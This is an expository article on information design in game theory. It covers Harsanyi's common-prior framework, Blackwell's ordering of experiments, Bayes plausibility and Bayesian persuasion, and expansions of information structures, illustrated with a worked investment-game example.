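# Expansions of information structures and Bayes plausibility in information design

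## Games in which players know different things

Information design is the part of game theory that studies how information affects what people do. The rules and payoffs of the game stay fixed, while how much the players learn before they act varies. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT worked out much of the theory for games with several players, and two ideas recur in it. An expansion gives players signals in addition to the ones they already have. Bayes plausibility is the condition that beliefs after a signal must average to the beliefs before it. Both ideas require a way of writing down who knows what, and the usual one goes back to John Harsanyi in the 1960s.

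Harsanyi's example has two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what the first firm thinks the second believes about the first firm's costs, since that belief will affect the second firm's price, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory. He proposed adding a lottery at the start of the game, in which chance draws each firm's costs and how much each firm finds out about its rival. Both firms know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own part of the result. Each firm then knows the rules but doesn't see some of chance's moves, as a card player doesn't see the other hands. Game theorists already knew how to analyze games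 of this kind.

### States, signals and Bayes' rule

The *state*, written θ, is whatever affects the payoffs and is uncertain to the players. In the price war, it is the pair of cost levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about its payoffs, so the state can represent both. The *prior*, ψ(θ), is the probability of each state before anyone has learned anything, and it is a *common prior* if all the players start from the same one. A *signal*, t, is what a player observes before acting, such as a survey result or a rumour. It is informative about the state if it is more likely in some states than in others.

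A player who has seen a signal replaces the prior with a *posterior belief*, using Bayes' rule:

Pr(θ | t) = ψ(θ) π(t|θ) ÷ Σ ψ(θ′) π(t|θ′)

Here π(t|θ) is the probability of the signal t in state θ, and the sum on the right runs over all states θ′ and equals the total probability of seeing t. Suppose that a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a consultant's verdict is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. After a favourable verdict, the probability that the project is good is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. The posterior equals the consultant's accuracy only because the prior is even. If only one project in four were good, the probability after the same verdict would be 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 57 per cent.

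The common prior is a substantive assumption. Harsanyi called a game consistent when each player's belief is the same distribution conditioned on what that player has seen. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, showed that this distribution is then essentially unique. In an inconsistent game no such distribution exists, and differences in information alone cannot explain the players' disagreement. The usual defence of the common prior is that people who disagree must have seen different things, and that whatever they saw belongs among their signals. One can doubt that people form beliefs this way, but the assumption lets us trace every difference in belief to a difference in information.

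### The basic game and the information structure

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) divides a game of incomplete information into two parts. The *basic game* G contains the players, each player i's set of actions Aᵢ and payoff uᵢ(a, θ) from an action profile a in state θ, the set of states Θ, and the common prior ψ. The *information structure* S describes what the players learn. It consists of a set of possible signals Tᵢ for each player and the probabilities π(t|θ), where t is a list of signals, one per player. These probabilities therefore determine both how accurate each signal is and how the signals depend on one another. The pair (G, S) fully describes the game.

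The papers differ slightly in their terminology and definitions. Bergemann and Morris call signals "types", as most game theorists do. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) defines the base game without the prior, which it holds fixed.

A small game of investment, which Bergemann and Morris use as their running example, shows what the cut is good for. One firm decides whether to invest. The state is good or bad, each with probability one half, and the payoffs are these:

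| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | −1 | x = 0.55 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

The basic game consists of that table and the even prior, and it can be combined with different information structures. Under the *null information structure*, the firm's signals add nothing to the prior. Investing then yields 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.55 = −0.225 on average, so the firm stays out. If the firm instead hears from the consultant with the 80 per cent record, investing yields an average of 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.24 after a favourable verdict and 0.2 × 0.55 − 0.8 = −0.69 after an unfavourable one. The firm therefore invests only after a favourable verdict, which is half the time, although the payoffs in the table have not changed.

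### Strategies, equilibrium and outcomes

A *strategy* tells a player what to do after each signal that the player might receive. It may call for chance, so formally it is a map from the player's own signals to probabilities over the player's own actions. A list of strategies, one per player, is a *Bayes Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain, after any signal, by switching to another action while the others keep to their strategies. With sᵢ for player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, the condition reads

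E[uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) | tᵢ]

for every player i, every signal tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ. The player takes the expectation over two unknowns at once, the state and the other players' signals, because the others' signals determine what they will do. With a single firm the second unknown drops out, and "invest after a favourable verdict, otherwise stay out" is the equilibrium under the consultant's information.

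A *decision rule* is a map σ(a|t, θ) from the state and all players' signals to probabilities over action profiles. Every list of strategies produces a decision rule, but some decision rules cannot be produced by any list of strategies, since a player cannot react to a state or a rival's signal that the player has not seen. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) gives an example. Two players each choose α or β. In one state they each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, while in the other they each get 1 for failing to match and 0 otherwise. The two states are equally likely and neither player learns anything about which one holds, so every pair of actions gives each player an expected payoff of one half. Suppose a decision rule picks (α, α) or (β, β) by a coin toss in the first state, and (α, β) or (β, α) by a coin toss in the second. Each player then gets 1 for certain.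 But the rule depends on the state, which the players do not know, so they could carry it out only if someone who knew the state privately told each of them what to play.

Neither player would learn anything about the state from their own whisper, because each hears α half the time in both states. Only the two whispers together are informative. The example does not need an actual whisperer. Morris and Ui construct a game in which the players' beliefs about the state are arbitrarily close to fifty-fifty and the only equilibrium is arbitrarily close to this decision rule. An analyst who recorded only the players' beliefs about the state would miss this outcome.

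The last term is *outcome*, the joint distribution of actions and states that play produces. A decision rule's outcome is the sum of σ(a|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ) over all signal lists t. For the firm with the consultant, the outcome puts probability 0.4 on investing in the good state, 0.1 on investing in the bad state, 0.1 on staying out in the good state and 0.4 on staying out in the bad state. The outcome leaves out the signals, so it suits an observer who can see the players' actions and the state but not the signals they received.

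### Beliefs about beliefs

With more than one player, a signal is also evidence about what the others have seen. A player's *first-order belief* is about the state, their *second-order belief* is about the state and the others' first-order beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi's lottery generates this whole hierarchy from one distribution, so nobody has to write it out. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva treat information as affecting behaviour through both beliefs about the state and *higher-order beliefs*, meaning all those from the second order up.

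The upper levels remain relevant, and the standard demonstration is the e-mail game that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. Manea's *Bayesian Games* works through a numerical version. Two players each choose α or β. Choosing β always yields a payoff of 0, while choosing α yields θ if the other player also chooses α and θ − 1 if not. The state θ is 2/5 or −2/5 with equal probability. If it were *common knowledge* that θ is 2/5 (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on for ever), then both choosing α would be an equilibrium with a payoff of 2/5 for each player.

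Instead, only player 1 learns θ. If θ = 2/5, player 1 sends player 2 an e-mail, which is lost with probability 1/2. Every message that arrives, including a confirmation, triggers a confirmation in reply, which is also lost with probability 1/2. The exchange stops when a message is lost.

In the bad state, player 1 chooses β because α loses whatever player 2 does. If player 2 receives no message, either none was sent (probability 1/2) or the first was lost (probability 1/4). Player 2 therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the bad state, in which player 1 chooses β, and chooses β as well. If player 1 sends a message and receives no confirmation, either the message was lost (probability 1/4) or the confirmation was (probability 1/8). The odds are again two to one that player 2 received no message and is choosing β, so player 1's expected payoff from α is at most 2/5 − 2/3, which is negative. The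 same odds apply at every later step. Both players therefore choose β even after a hundred messages have gone through, when each knows that the state is good, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

Manea then changes one number, from −2/5 to 6/5, so that α is the better choice in the state without e-mails whatever the partner does. The same chain of reasoning now leads both players always to choose α. After a long exchange of messages, the players' beliefs in the two versions are almost identical at every level anyone would be likely to consider, yet their behaviour is opposite, solely because of a state that both players know has not occurred.

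Bergemann and colleagues show that two information structures lead to close equilibrium outcomes in every basic game only if the players' beliefs are close and there is a high probability that this closeness is approximately common knowledge.

### Events on and off the equilibrium path

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of what the player has observed, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. An event is *on path* in an equilibrium if it has positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies, and *off path* otherwise.

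The same action can be on path or off path, depending on the information structure and the equilibrium. Suppose that a lender who knows nothing about the state watches the firm in the investment game. If the firm has the consultant's verdict and acts on it, investment is on path, and a lender who sees it raises the probability of the good state from 0.5 to 0.8. If the firm has no information, it never invests in equilibrium. Staying out is then on path and uninformative, so the lender's belief remains at 0.5. Investment is off path, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine the lender's belief after seeing it, because the formula divides zero by zero. The lender may conclude that the firm made a mistake or that it had information after all.

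This matters once players move in sequence, because what the lender would believe if the firm invested may be the reason the firm never does. The weakest equilibrium concept that *Equilibrium Refinements* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out for such games specifies beliefs as well as strategies, and requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path. Wolitzky describes it as often too permissive to be useful, and there are various competing stricter alternatives.

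### What an information designer does

In information design, a designer chooses what extra information the players receive. In Bergemann and Morris's account, the designer first commits to a rule for sending the players messages. Chance then draws the state, and the players receive the signals they would have had anyway. They also receive messages according to the rule, then act and get their payoffs. The designer cannot force, forbid or pay for an action, and does not need to know the state. For example, a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test determines how the result will vary with the patient's condition without knowing the condition.

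On the *literal* reading, such a person exists. In the investment game, it might be a government that wants the firm to invest in either state and controls what the firm learns about its prospects. Bergemann and Morris concede that the commitment may be hard to believe in many settings. A government that has promised candour, for example, will be tempted to withhold bad news. Bergemann and Morris also make the generous assumption that when several equilibria are possible, the players settle on the one the designer prefers.

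On the *metaphorical* reading, which Bergemann and Morris emphasise, the designer is imagined by an analyst who knows the basic game and some of what the players have learned, but cannot rule out that they have learned more. To find the largest value that some quantity could take, the analyst supposes that the designer wants to maximise it and can give the players any further information. Bergemann and Morris, with Tibor Heumann, used this method in 2015 to bound how much total output can fluctuate in an economy where each producer is unsure about productivity and nobody is trying to make output fluctuate. The two awkward assumptions also matter less here, since an imaginary designer has no promise to break, and an analyst who wants to know what could happen has good reason to count the favourable equilibria.

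The mathematics is the same on both readings. The first step is to find every outcome that some extra information could bring about, and the second is to pick the best of them by a given standard. Only the second step depends on anyone's aims, so in the investment game the set of possible outcomes is the same whether the government wants investment, wants to prevent it, or there is no government at all.

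## One decision maker: Blackwell's order and Bayes plausibility, 1951–2011

Finding every outcome that extra information could bring about is easiest with a single player, who doesn't have to consider anyone else's signals. We mainly need two results for this case. Blackwell's theorem, which the statistician David Blackwell and others proved in the early 1950s, gives the conditions under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. Bayes plausibility describes all the beliefs that a source of information can produce. Using both results, we can solve the investment game for a government that wants the firm to invest.

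### Adding noise to a signal

Statisticians call an information structure for one person an *experiment*. With finitely many states and signals, it is a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each signal. The entry π(t|θ) is the probability of signal t in state θ, so each row adds up to 1.

Suppose that a drug cures a patient with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad. A trial on one patient is an experiment P with two signals, cured and not cured. A trial on two patients is an experiment Q with four signals: both cured, only the first cured, only the second cured, and neither. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, connects two such experiments by a matrix product:

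```
             Q                     M           P

| 9/16  3/16  3/16  1/16 |      | 1  0 |
| 1/16  3/16  3/16  9/16 |  ×   | 1  0 |  =  | 3/4  1/4 |
                                | 0  1 |     | 1/4  3/4 |
                                | 0  1 |
```

The top row of Q and P gives the probabilities for the good drug, and the bottom row those for the bad one. M describes a person who has the results for both patients and forgets the second. If the first patient recovered, this person reports "cured" whatever happened to the second, so the first two rows of M are the same. The probability of that report for a good drug is 9/16 + 3/16, or 3/4, as in P.

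P is a *garbling* of Q if P = QM for some matrix M whose entries are non-negative and whose rows each add up to 1. The probabilities in M may depend on the signal from Q but not on the state, so someone who sees only that signal can apply M. Garbling can also involve chance. If a clerk miscopies a random quarter of the verdicts of the consultant who is right 80 per cent of the time, the copies are right 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65 per cent of the time.

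The definition compares each experiment taken alone. A consultant who is right 65 per cent of the time therefore provides a garbling of the 80 per cent consultant's verdict even if the two have never met, because the probabilities are the same as the clerk's. But the clerk's copy is useless to a firm that has seen the original, while a second consultant whose errors are independent can still be useful. With an even prior, a favourable verdict from the better consultant puts the probability of the good state at 0.8. This rises to 0.88 if the weaker consultant agrees and falls to 0.68 if the weaker consultant disagrees. So a signal can be worse than the one a player already has and still be worth adding to it. How much it adds depends on how the two are correlated, which neither matrix shows.

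### Blackwell's theorem

Take any two experiments Q and P about the same states. Blackwell's theorem is that these conditions are equivalent:

- *Garbling.* P is a garbling of Q.
- *Feasibility.* Whatever the set of actions, every outcome that some strategy produces with P is also one that some strategy produces with Q.
- *Value.* In every decision problem and for every prior, the best expected payoff with Q is at least as high as with P.

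If these conditions hold, Q is *more informative* than P. The comparison is weak, so every experiment is more informative than itself. The garbling condition involves only probabilities, so one can check it without knowing anyone's payoffs. The value condition must hold for every possible set of payoffs, so it is surprising that the two conditions are equivalent.

Three of the steps are short. Garbling implies feasibility because someone who has Q can imitate any strategy for P by privately adding the noise M and then following that strategy. Feasibility implies value because the best choice from a larger set of outcomes is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller set it contains. To show that feasibility implies garbling, suppose the available actions are to report one of P's signals. A person with P can report truthfully. By feasibility, a person with Q has a strategy that gives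 the same reports with the same probabilities in each state, and that strategy is the matrix M.

The remaining step, from value to feasibility, is the hardest. Suppose that some outcome is feasible with P but not with Q. The outcomes feasible with Q form a closed set, which is convex because a person can randomize between two strategies. A plane therefore separates the missing outcome from the set. The plane has one coefficient for each pair of an action and a state, so its coefficients can serve as a payoff function. With these payoffs and an even prior, a person with P can do strictly better than anyone with Q. Hence if Q is never worse than P in any decision problem, every outcome feasible with P is also feasible with Q. Liang takes this version of the argument from a 2019 paper by Henrique de Oliveira.

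The theorem is the work of several people. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, started from a definition that Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had sent him privately, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it lets a statistician attain every pattern of expected losses across the states that the other does. He proved that if the second experiment is a garbling of the first, then the first is more informative. He also proved the converse for two states, but left it open for more. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many experimental results, gave a new proof, and removed that restriction.

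A more informative experiment does not help in every decision problem. Suppose the task is to guess whether the drug is good, with an even prior and a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. A trial on one patient gives an expected payoff of 3/4. So does a trial on two, because the second result either confirms the first or leaves the guesser at fifty-fifty. The second patient does help a firm with the investment game's payoffs, which gains 0.55 from a good project and loses 1 on a bad one. With one patient, the firm invests if the patient recovers, and its expected payoff before the trial is 0.081. With two, it invests only if both recover, and its expected payoff rises to 0.123.

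### Experiments that the order cannot rank

Most pairs of experiments have no ranking. Suppose that a lenient inspector passes every good project and half of the bad ones, while a strict inspector rejects every bad project and half of the good ones. In the investment game, the firm invests only in projects that pass, so the lenient inspector is worth 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 to the firm and the strict inspector 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. If the gain from a good project rises from 0.55 to 3, the firm invests even without an inspector, for an expected payoff of 1. The strict inspector then adds nothing, since the firm invests even after a rejection. The lenient inspector raises the payoff to 1.25 by identifying half of the bad projects. The firm therefore prefers the strict inspector, whose pass proves that a project is good, when it would not invest without an inspection. Otherwise it prefers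 the lenient inspector, whose rejection proves that a project is bad.

Blackwell showed that with two states and two signals, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when, starting from an even prior, the range between its two posteriors contains the range between the other's. The lenient inspector leaves the probability of a good project at 0 or 2/3, and the strict one leaves it at 1/3 or 1. Neither range contains the other, so neither inspection is more informative.

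Blackwell applied this to a problem in sampling. A statistician knows how common each of two characteristics is and wants to find out whether they are independent or related in one specified way. Each observation can be a person with the first characteristic, with the second, without the first or without the second, and the statistician then checks for the other characteristic. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of people carry a gene, 30 per cent have a disease, and either 3 or 6 per cent have both. From an even prior, the posterior probability that the two are related is as follows:

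| Person sampled | Other characteristic present | Other characteristic absent |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Has the disease | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Does not have the disease | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Non-carrier | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The carriers' range contains all the others. Blackwell's general answer is to sample from the rarest of the four groups. The ranking carries over to repeated independent observations, so this answer holds for any sample size and any use the statistician makes of the result. The ranking does not place sampling people with the disease above or below sampling people without it.

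With three states, a small change in a test can undo a ranking. Consider a test that comes out positive with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three states. By Blackwell's calculation, it is more informative than another test with two results only if the other test's middle probability is exactly halfway between its outer two. It is more informative than a test with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but not than one with 0.4, 0.51 and 0.6. Blackwell took this as a sign of how demanding the order is beyond two states. The order is so demanding because it requires all possible decision makers to agree, whatever their payoffs.

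The value condition also depends on Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) examines people who in effect apply Bayes' rule to a continuously distorted version of their beliefs. It cites Whitmeyer's result that, under any such updating rule except Bayes' rule itself, a more informative experiment leaves the person worse off in some decision problem, as judged by an outside observer.

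### Which beliefs a signal can produce

Before a signal arrives, its recipient doesn't know which posterior it will lead to. An experiment therefore produces a probability distribution over posteriors. Write μ for a posterior belief, μ(θ) for the probability it gives to state θ, and τ(μ) for the probability that the recipient ends up with it. The distribution τ is *Bayes plausible* if the posteriors average to the prior:

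Σ τ(μ) μ(θ) = ψ(θ) for every state θ,

where the sum runs over the posteriors. For the consultant with the 80 per cent record and an even prior, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If only one project in four is good, the consultant's verdict is favourable with probability 0.35, which leads to a posterior of 0.571, and unfavourable with probability 0.65, which leads to 0.077. The average is again 0.25.

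Every experiment has this property. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after signal t gives state θ the probability ψ(θ) π(t|θ) divided by the total probability of t. Multiplying by that total probability leaves ψ(θ) π(t|θ), and summing over all signals gives ψ(θ), because the probabilities π(t|θ) in a given state sum to 1. Liang explains the intuition this way: a person who expects more information to change their mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

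The converse is more useful, and it is what makes information design tractable. Suppose that someone proposes a list of posteriors with weights τ(μ) that average to the prior, and that the prior gives every state a positive probability. Create one signal for each posterior on the list, and let it occur in state θ with probability

π(μ|θ) = μ(θ) τ(μ) ÷ ψ(θ).

These are valid probabilities. They are non-negative, and their sum over the signals, Σ μ(θ) τ(μ) ÷ ψ(θ), equals 1 because τ is Bayes plausible. They also produce the intended beliefs. The prior probability of θ times the probability of the signal in θ is μ(θ) τ(μ), and adding this over the states gives τ(μ), the total probability of the signal. Bayes' rule divides μ(θ) τ(μ) by τ(μ), which gives μ(θ). So the only restriction on a rational recipient's beliefs is that they average to the prior.

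*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) based a theory of persuasion on this construction. In its example, a judge thinks that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, chooses what investigation to conduct, and must report the result in full. An investigation that settled the matter would lead to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor would prefer the judge's posterior to be 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which is possible because the average posterior, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, equals the prior of 0.3. By the formula, the incriminating result must then occur with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 if not. The judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, despite knowing that 70 per cent of defendants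 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow did not claim to have discovered the property. Blackwell had remarked in 1951 that, for an even prior, experiments correspond to the distributions of posteriors whose mean is the prior. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used the general construction, now usually called splitting, in work on repeated games that they wrote in the 1960s and published as a book in 1995. In their setting, two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows which of several possible games it is. Payoffs are long-run averages, so the informed player's early moves don't directly affect them and can serve only as signals. By choosing those moves with different probabilities in different games, the informed player can split the opponent's prior into any set of posteriors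 that averages back to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that the mathematics of the two problems is the same.

### More information means more spread

Bayes plausibility also lets us state Blackwell's order in terms of beliefs. With an even prior on the drug, a trial on one patient moves the probability that it is good to 3/4 or 1/4, with equal chances. A trial on two patients moves it to 9/10 with probability 5/16, to 1/2 with probability 3/8, and to 1/10 with probability 5/16. Someone who sees the results one at a time and is at 3/4 after the first patient will move to 9/10 with probability 5/8 or back to 1/2 with probability 3/8. The first posterior is the prior for the second result, so Bayes plausibility applies again, and 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4.

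Each belief after one patient has spread into several beliefs whose average is the original belief. Statisticians call the new distribution a *mean-preserving spread* of the old one. One experiment is more informative than another exactly when, for every prior, its distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. Blackwell proved in 1951 that this condition is equivalent to the less informative experiment being a garbling of the more informative one.

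Spreading a decision maker's beliefs around the same average can't lower its expected payoff. In the investment game, let p be the probability of the good state. The firm gets 0 from staying out and 0.55p − (1 − p) = 1.55p − 1 from investing, so its best payoff is the larger of 0 and 1.55p − 1. The graph of this payoff is flat and then rises in a straight line, so the payoff is convex, and its average over two beliefs is never below its value at the average belief. The best payoff is convex in any decision problem because it is the largest of several straight lines (or planes, with more states), one for each action.

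Spread in this sense is different from variance. The posteriors of the lenient and the strict inspector have the same variance, 1/12, but neither experiment is more informative than the other. Variance could be used to rank every pair of experiments, but some of those rankings would be wrong for some decision makers.

A similar problem arises when beliefs are replaced by expected values. Suppose that the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the recipient cares only about its expected value, as a buyer might about quality. No signal can make the expected value −1 half the time and 1 half the time, even though these values average to the prior mean of 0. The recipient would always have to be certain that the state is −1 or 1, and sometimes it is 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow pointed out this difficulty. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica,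 2016) used Blackwell's theorem to characterise the distributions of expected values that signals can produce. The theorem applies because any signal is a garbling of one that reveals the state, so the expected values can be no more spread out than the state itself.

### A government that wants investment

We return to the investment game, with a firm that has no information of its own and a government that wants it to invest whatever the state. The government can choose any experiment.

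There are infinitely many experiments, but the government need only consider those whose signals are recommendations. Each signal leads the firm either to invest or to stay out, so the government could replace every signal that leads to investment with "invest" and every other signal with "stay out". The firm would still follow these recommendations, because if investing is worthwhile after each of several signals, it is also worthwhile when the firm knows only that it received one of them. The government therefore only has to choose two numbers, the probability of recommending investment in the bad state, p_B, and in the good state, p_G.

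The firm must be willing to follow the advice, a condition that Bergemann and Morris call *obedience*. A firm that hears "invest" compares the expected gain with the expected loss, and it obeys if

0.5 × p_G × 0.55 ≥ 0.5 × p_B × 1, or p_B ≤ 0.55 p_G.

There is a matching condition for the advice to stay out, but it never binds here, since the firm would stay out anyway without information. The possible pairs (p_B, p_G) form a triangle. One corner is (0, 0), where the firm learns nothing and never invests. Another is (0, 1), where it learns the state and invests only in the good one. The last is (0.55, 1), which maximises the probability of investment. The government recommends investment always in the good state and with probability 0.55 in the bad state:

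| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| "Stay out" | 0.225 | 0 |

The firm invests with probability 0.775, compared with 0.5 if it knew the state. After "invest", the probability of the good state is 0.5 ÷ 0.775 = 1/1.55, or about 0.645. After "stay out", it is 0. The weighted average is 0.775 × 0.645 + 0.225 × 0 = 0.5, as Bayes plausibility requires. The government's signal is equivalent to an inspection that passes 55 per cent of bad projects, compared with 50 per cent for the inspector above.

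The firm gains nothing from the government's experiment. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.275 = 0, the same as with no information, whereas full disclosure would be worth 0.275 to it. Of all the inspectors who pass every good project, the government has chosen the strictest one whose verdict is worthless to this firm. The experiment is still strictly more informative than the null information structure, and a firm with a larger gain at stake would profit from it.

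The solution relies on the firm investing when it is indifferent, but this assumption matters little. If the firm stayed out when indifferent, the government could recommend investment in the bad state with probability 0.54. Investing would then be strictly better for the firm, and the total probability of investment would fall only from 0.775 to 0.77.

### The same answer from a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems by looking at beliefs instead of recommendations. Let v(p) be the government's payoff when the firm believes that the state is good with probability p. The graph of v is a single step, because v(p) is 0 when p is below 1/1.55, where the firm stays out, and 1 when p is 1/1.55 or higher.

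Suppose the government splits the prior into two posteriors. Its expected payoff is the average of v at those posteriors, which is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. The government's best payoff is therefore the highest point above the prior that any such line reaches. Repeating this for every prior gives a new curve V, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v. Aumann and Maschler called V the *concavification* of v. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

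Here the string has height 1.55p from the origin to the edge of the step, at p = 1/1.55, and height 1 after that. At the prior of 0.5, V is 1.55 × 0.5 = 0.775. The two ends of the sloping part are the posteriors 0 and 1/1.55, the same as before.

The graph also shows why using more signals could not do better. The step function v never rises above the line 1.55p, so the government's expected payoff is at most 1.55 times the average posterior. By Bayes plausibility that average is 0.5, so no experiment can give the government an expected payoff above 0.775.

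The shape of v determines how much a designer should disclose. If v is concave, splitting the prior can only lower the average, so the designer should disclose nothing. If v is convex, full disclosure is best. This is always so when the designer and the decision maker have the same payoffs, which is the case Blackwell's value condition covers. The step function is neither concave nor convex, so the government reveals only part of what it could. A government that wanted to prevent investment would disclose nothing, since the firm already stays out.

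Two features of the solution hold much more widely. When the firm does what the government likes least, it is certain that this is the right choice, and when it invests, it is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, under an optimal signal, a receiver who takes an action that is the sender's worst in every state is certain that the action is right. They also show that, when the receiver has finitely many actions and the sender gains from persuasion, an optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions at any posterior that rules out no state, apart from some knife-edge cases. Both results hold because the sender could otherwise move a little more probability to the favourable signal.

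Drawing the graph is practical only with two or three states. Bergemann and Morris prefer to use the obedience conditions, which are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, so a standard linear program can find the best probabilities. With several players, their beliefs about one another matter as well as their beliefs about the state. Concavification still applies in repeated games, however, where Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend Aumann and Maschler's result to payoffs that need not be long-run averages. The most that the maximising player can guarantee is still the concavification of the value the game would have if nobody revealed anything, although the game itself may no longer have a value.

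### Must the designer keep its word?

All of this assumes that the government sticks to its rule. If it could choose its advice after seeing the state, it would always recommend investment, even in the bad state, where the rule requires it to advise against investment 45 per cent of the time. A firm that understands this will ignore the advice, keep its belief at 0.5 and stay out, so the probability of investment falls from 0.775 to 0. Most earlier models of communication gave the sender much less power to commit, and Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that their assumption is strong.

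Their main reply is that the sender often chooses a test rather than a message. A government may be unable to commit to lying with a fixed probability, but it can set up an inspection that catches 45 per cent of bad projects and publish the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow list similar cases. The US Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Leading journals consider the results of a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A school can adopt coarse grades, and a software company can offer a limited free trial whose results the customer sees directly.

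They also show that the sender does not have to commit to revealing the test result. The equilibrium outcomes are the same if the sender sees the result privately and can hide it but not forge it, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran. In the investment game, a firm that hears nothing can infer that the project failed, so the government gains nothing by hiding a failure. Nor would the government want to run another test after seeing the first result, because more evidence after a pass could only discourage the firm, and after a failure the firm is already certain.

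These replies narrow the assumption, but the receiver must still know what test the sender chose, the results must be hard to fake, and the sender must control all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede the last point in a footnote, which says that if an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor has to report that as well. This matters more than the footnote suggests, because an optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent. A firm that has heard "invest" holds a belief of exactly 0.645, so the slightest bad news from anyone else would stop it from investing.

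If the sender cannot commit at all, the outcome depends on what the receiver would believe after an unexpected message (beliefs off the equilibrium path). But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game between the same two parties, with the same payoffs, gives the sender more than commitment does. The government can therefore never get the firm to invest with a probability above 0.775 through communication alone, whether or not it can commit. An analyst who uses the designer only to find out what could happen is looking for this upper bound.

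## Expansions and Bayes correlated equilibrium, 2013–2016

The firm in the investment game knew nothing until the government advised it, but most players already have some information, and so do their opponents. An analyst may know part of this information, suspect that there is more, and want to know which outcomes are possible. Bergemann and Morris (2016) characterised all of these outcomes in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. Their characterisation depends on a definition of extra information that covers several players at once.

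### Adding signals to an information structure

A *combination* of two information structures is a third structure in which every player sees a signal from each. The two sets of signals can depend on each other in any way, as long as each set, taken alone, keeps its original probabilities in every state.

Two structures usually have many combinations. For example, the consultant is right 80 per cent of the time, and a second source might be right 65 per cent. If the second source is the clerk who miscopies a quarter of the verdicts, both are right 60 per cent of the time. If it is another consultant whose errors are independent, both are right 52 per cent of the time. The figure can range from 45 per cent, if the two are never wrong together, to 65 per cent, if the weaker source is right only when the better one is.

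An *expansion* of S is a combination of S with any other structure. Koh (2022), in *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*, gives the definition in a convenient form. The structure S* = (T*, π*) is an expansion of S = (T, π) if

T*ᵢ = Tᵢ × T̃ᵢ for every player i, and π*(t, t̃|θ) = π(t|θ) λ(t̃|t, θ).

Each player i sees the original signal tᵢ and an extra signal t̃ᵢ. The rule λ gives the probability of each list of extra signals t̃, given the state θ and the list of original signals t. These probabilities add up to 1 for any t and θ, so summing the joint probability π*(t, t̃|θ) over t̃ gives π(t|θ). The original signals are therefore as accurate as before.

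The rule λ can depend on the state and on everyone's original signals because real sources of information can depend on either or both. The independent consultant's verdict depends only on the state, and the clerk's copy depends only on the first verdict. An auditor who re-examines a project only after an unfavourable verdict produces a signal that depends on both. With several players, one firm may hear a leak about a rival's survey, so its extra signal depends on the rival's original one. If λ could not depend on the state, players could learn from the extra signals only what they already knew between them.

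Expansion is an order on information structures, up to relabeling of the signals. Every structure expands itself, since each player's extra signal can take a single value. If S′ expands S by a rule λ, and S″ expands S′ by a rule μ, then S″ expands S, because each player's two extra signals can be treated as one. The joint probability of the extra signals is λ(t̃|t, θ) μ(t̂|t, t̃, θ). Every structure expands the null structure, because the null structure gives players no signals and so any signal is extra.

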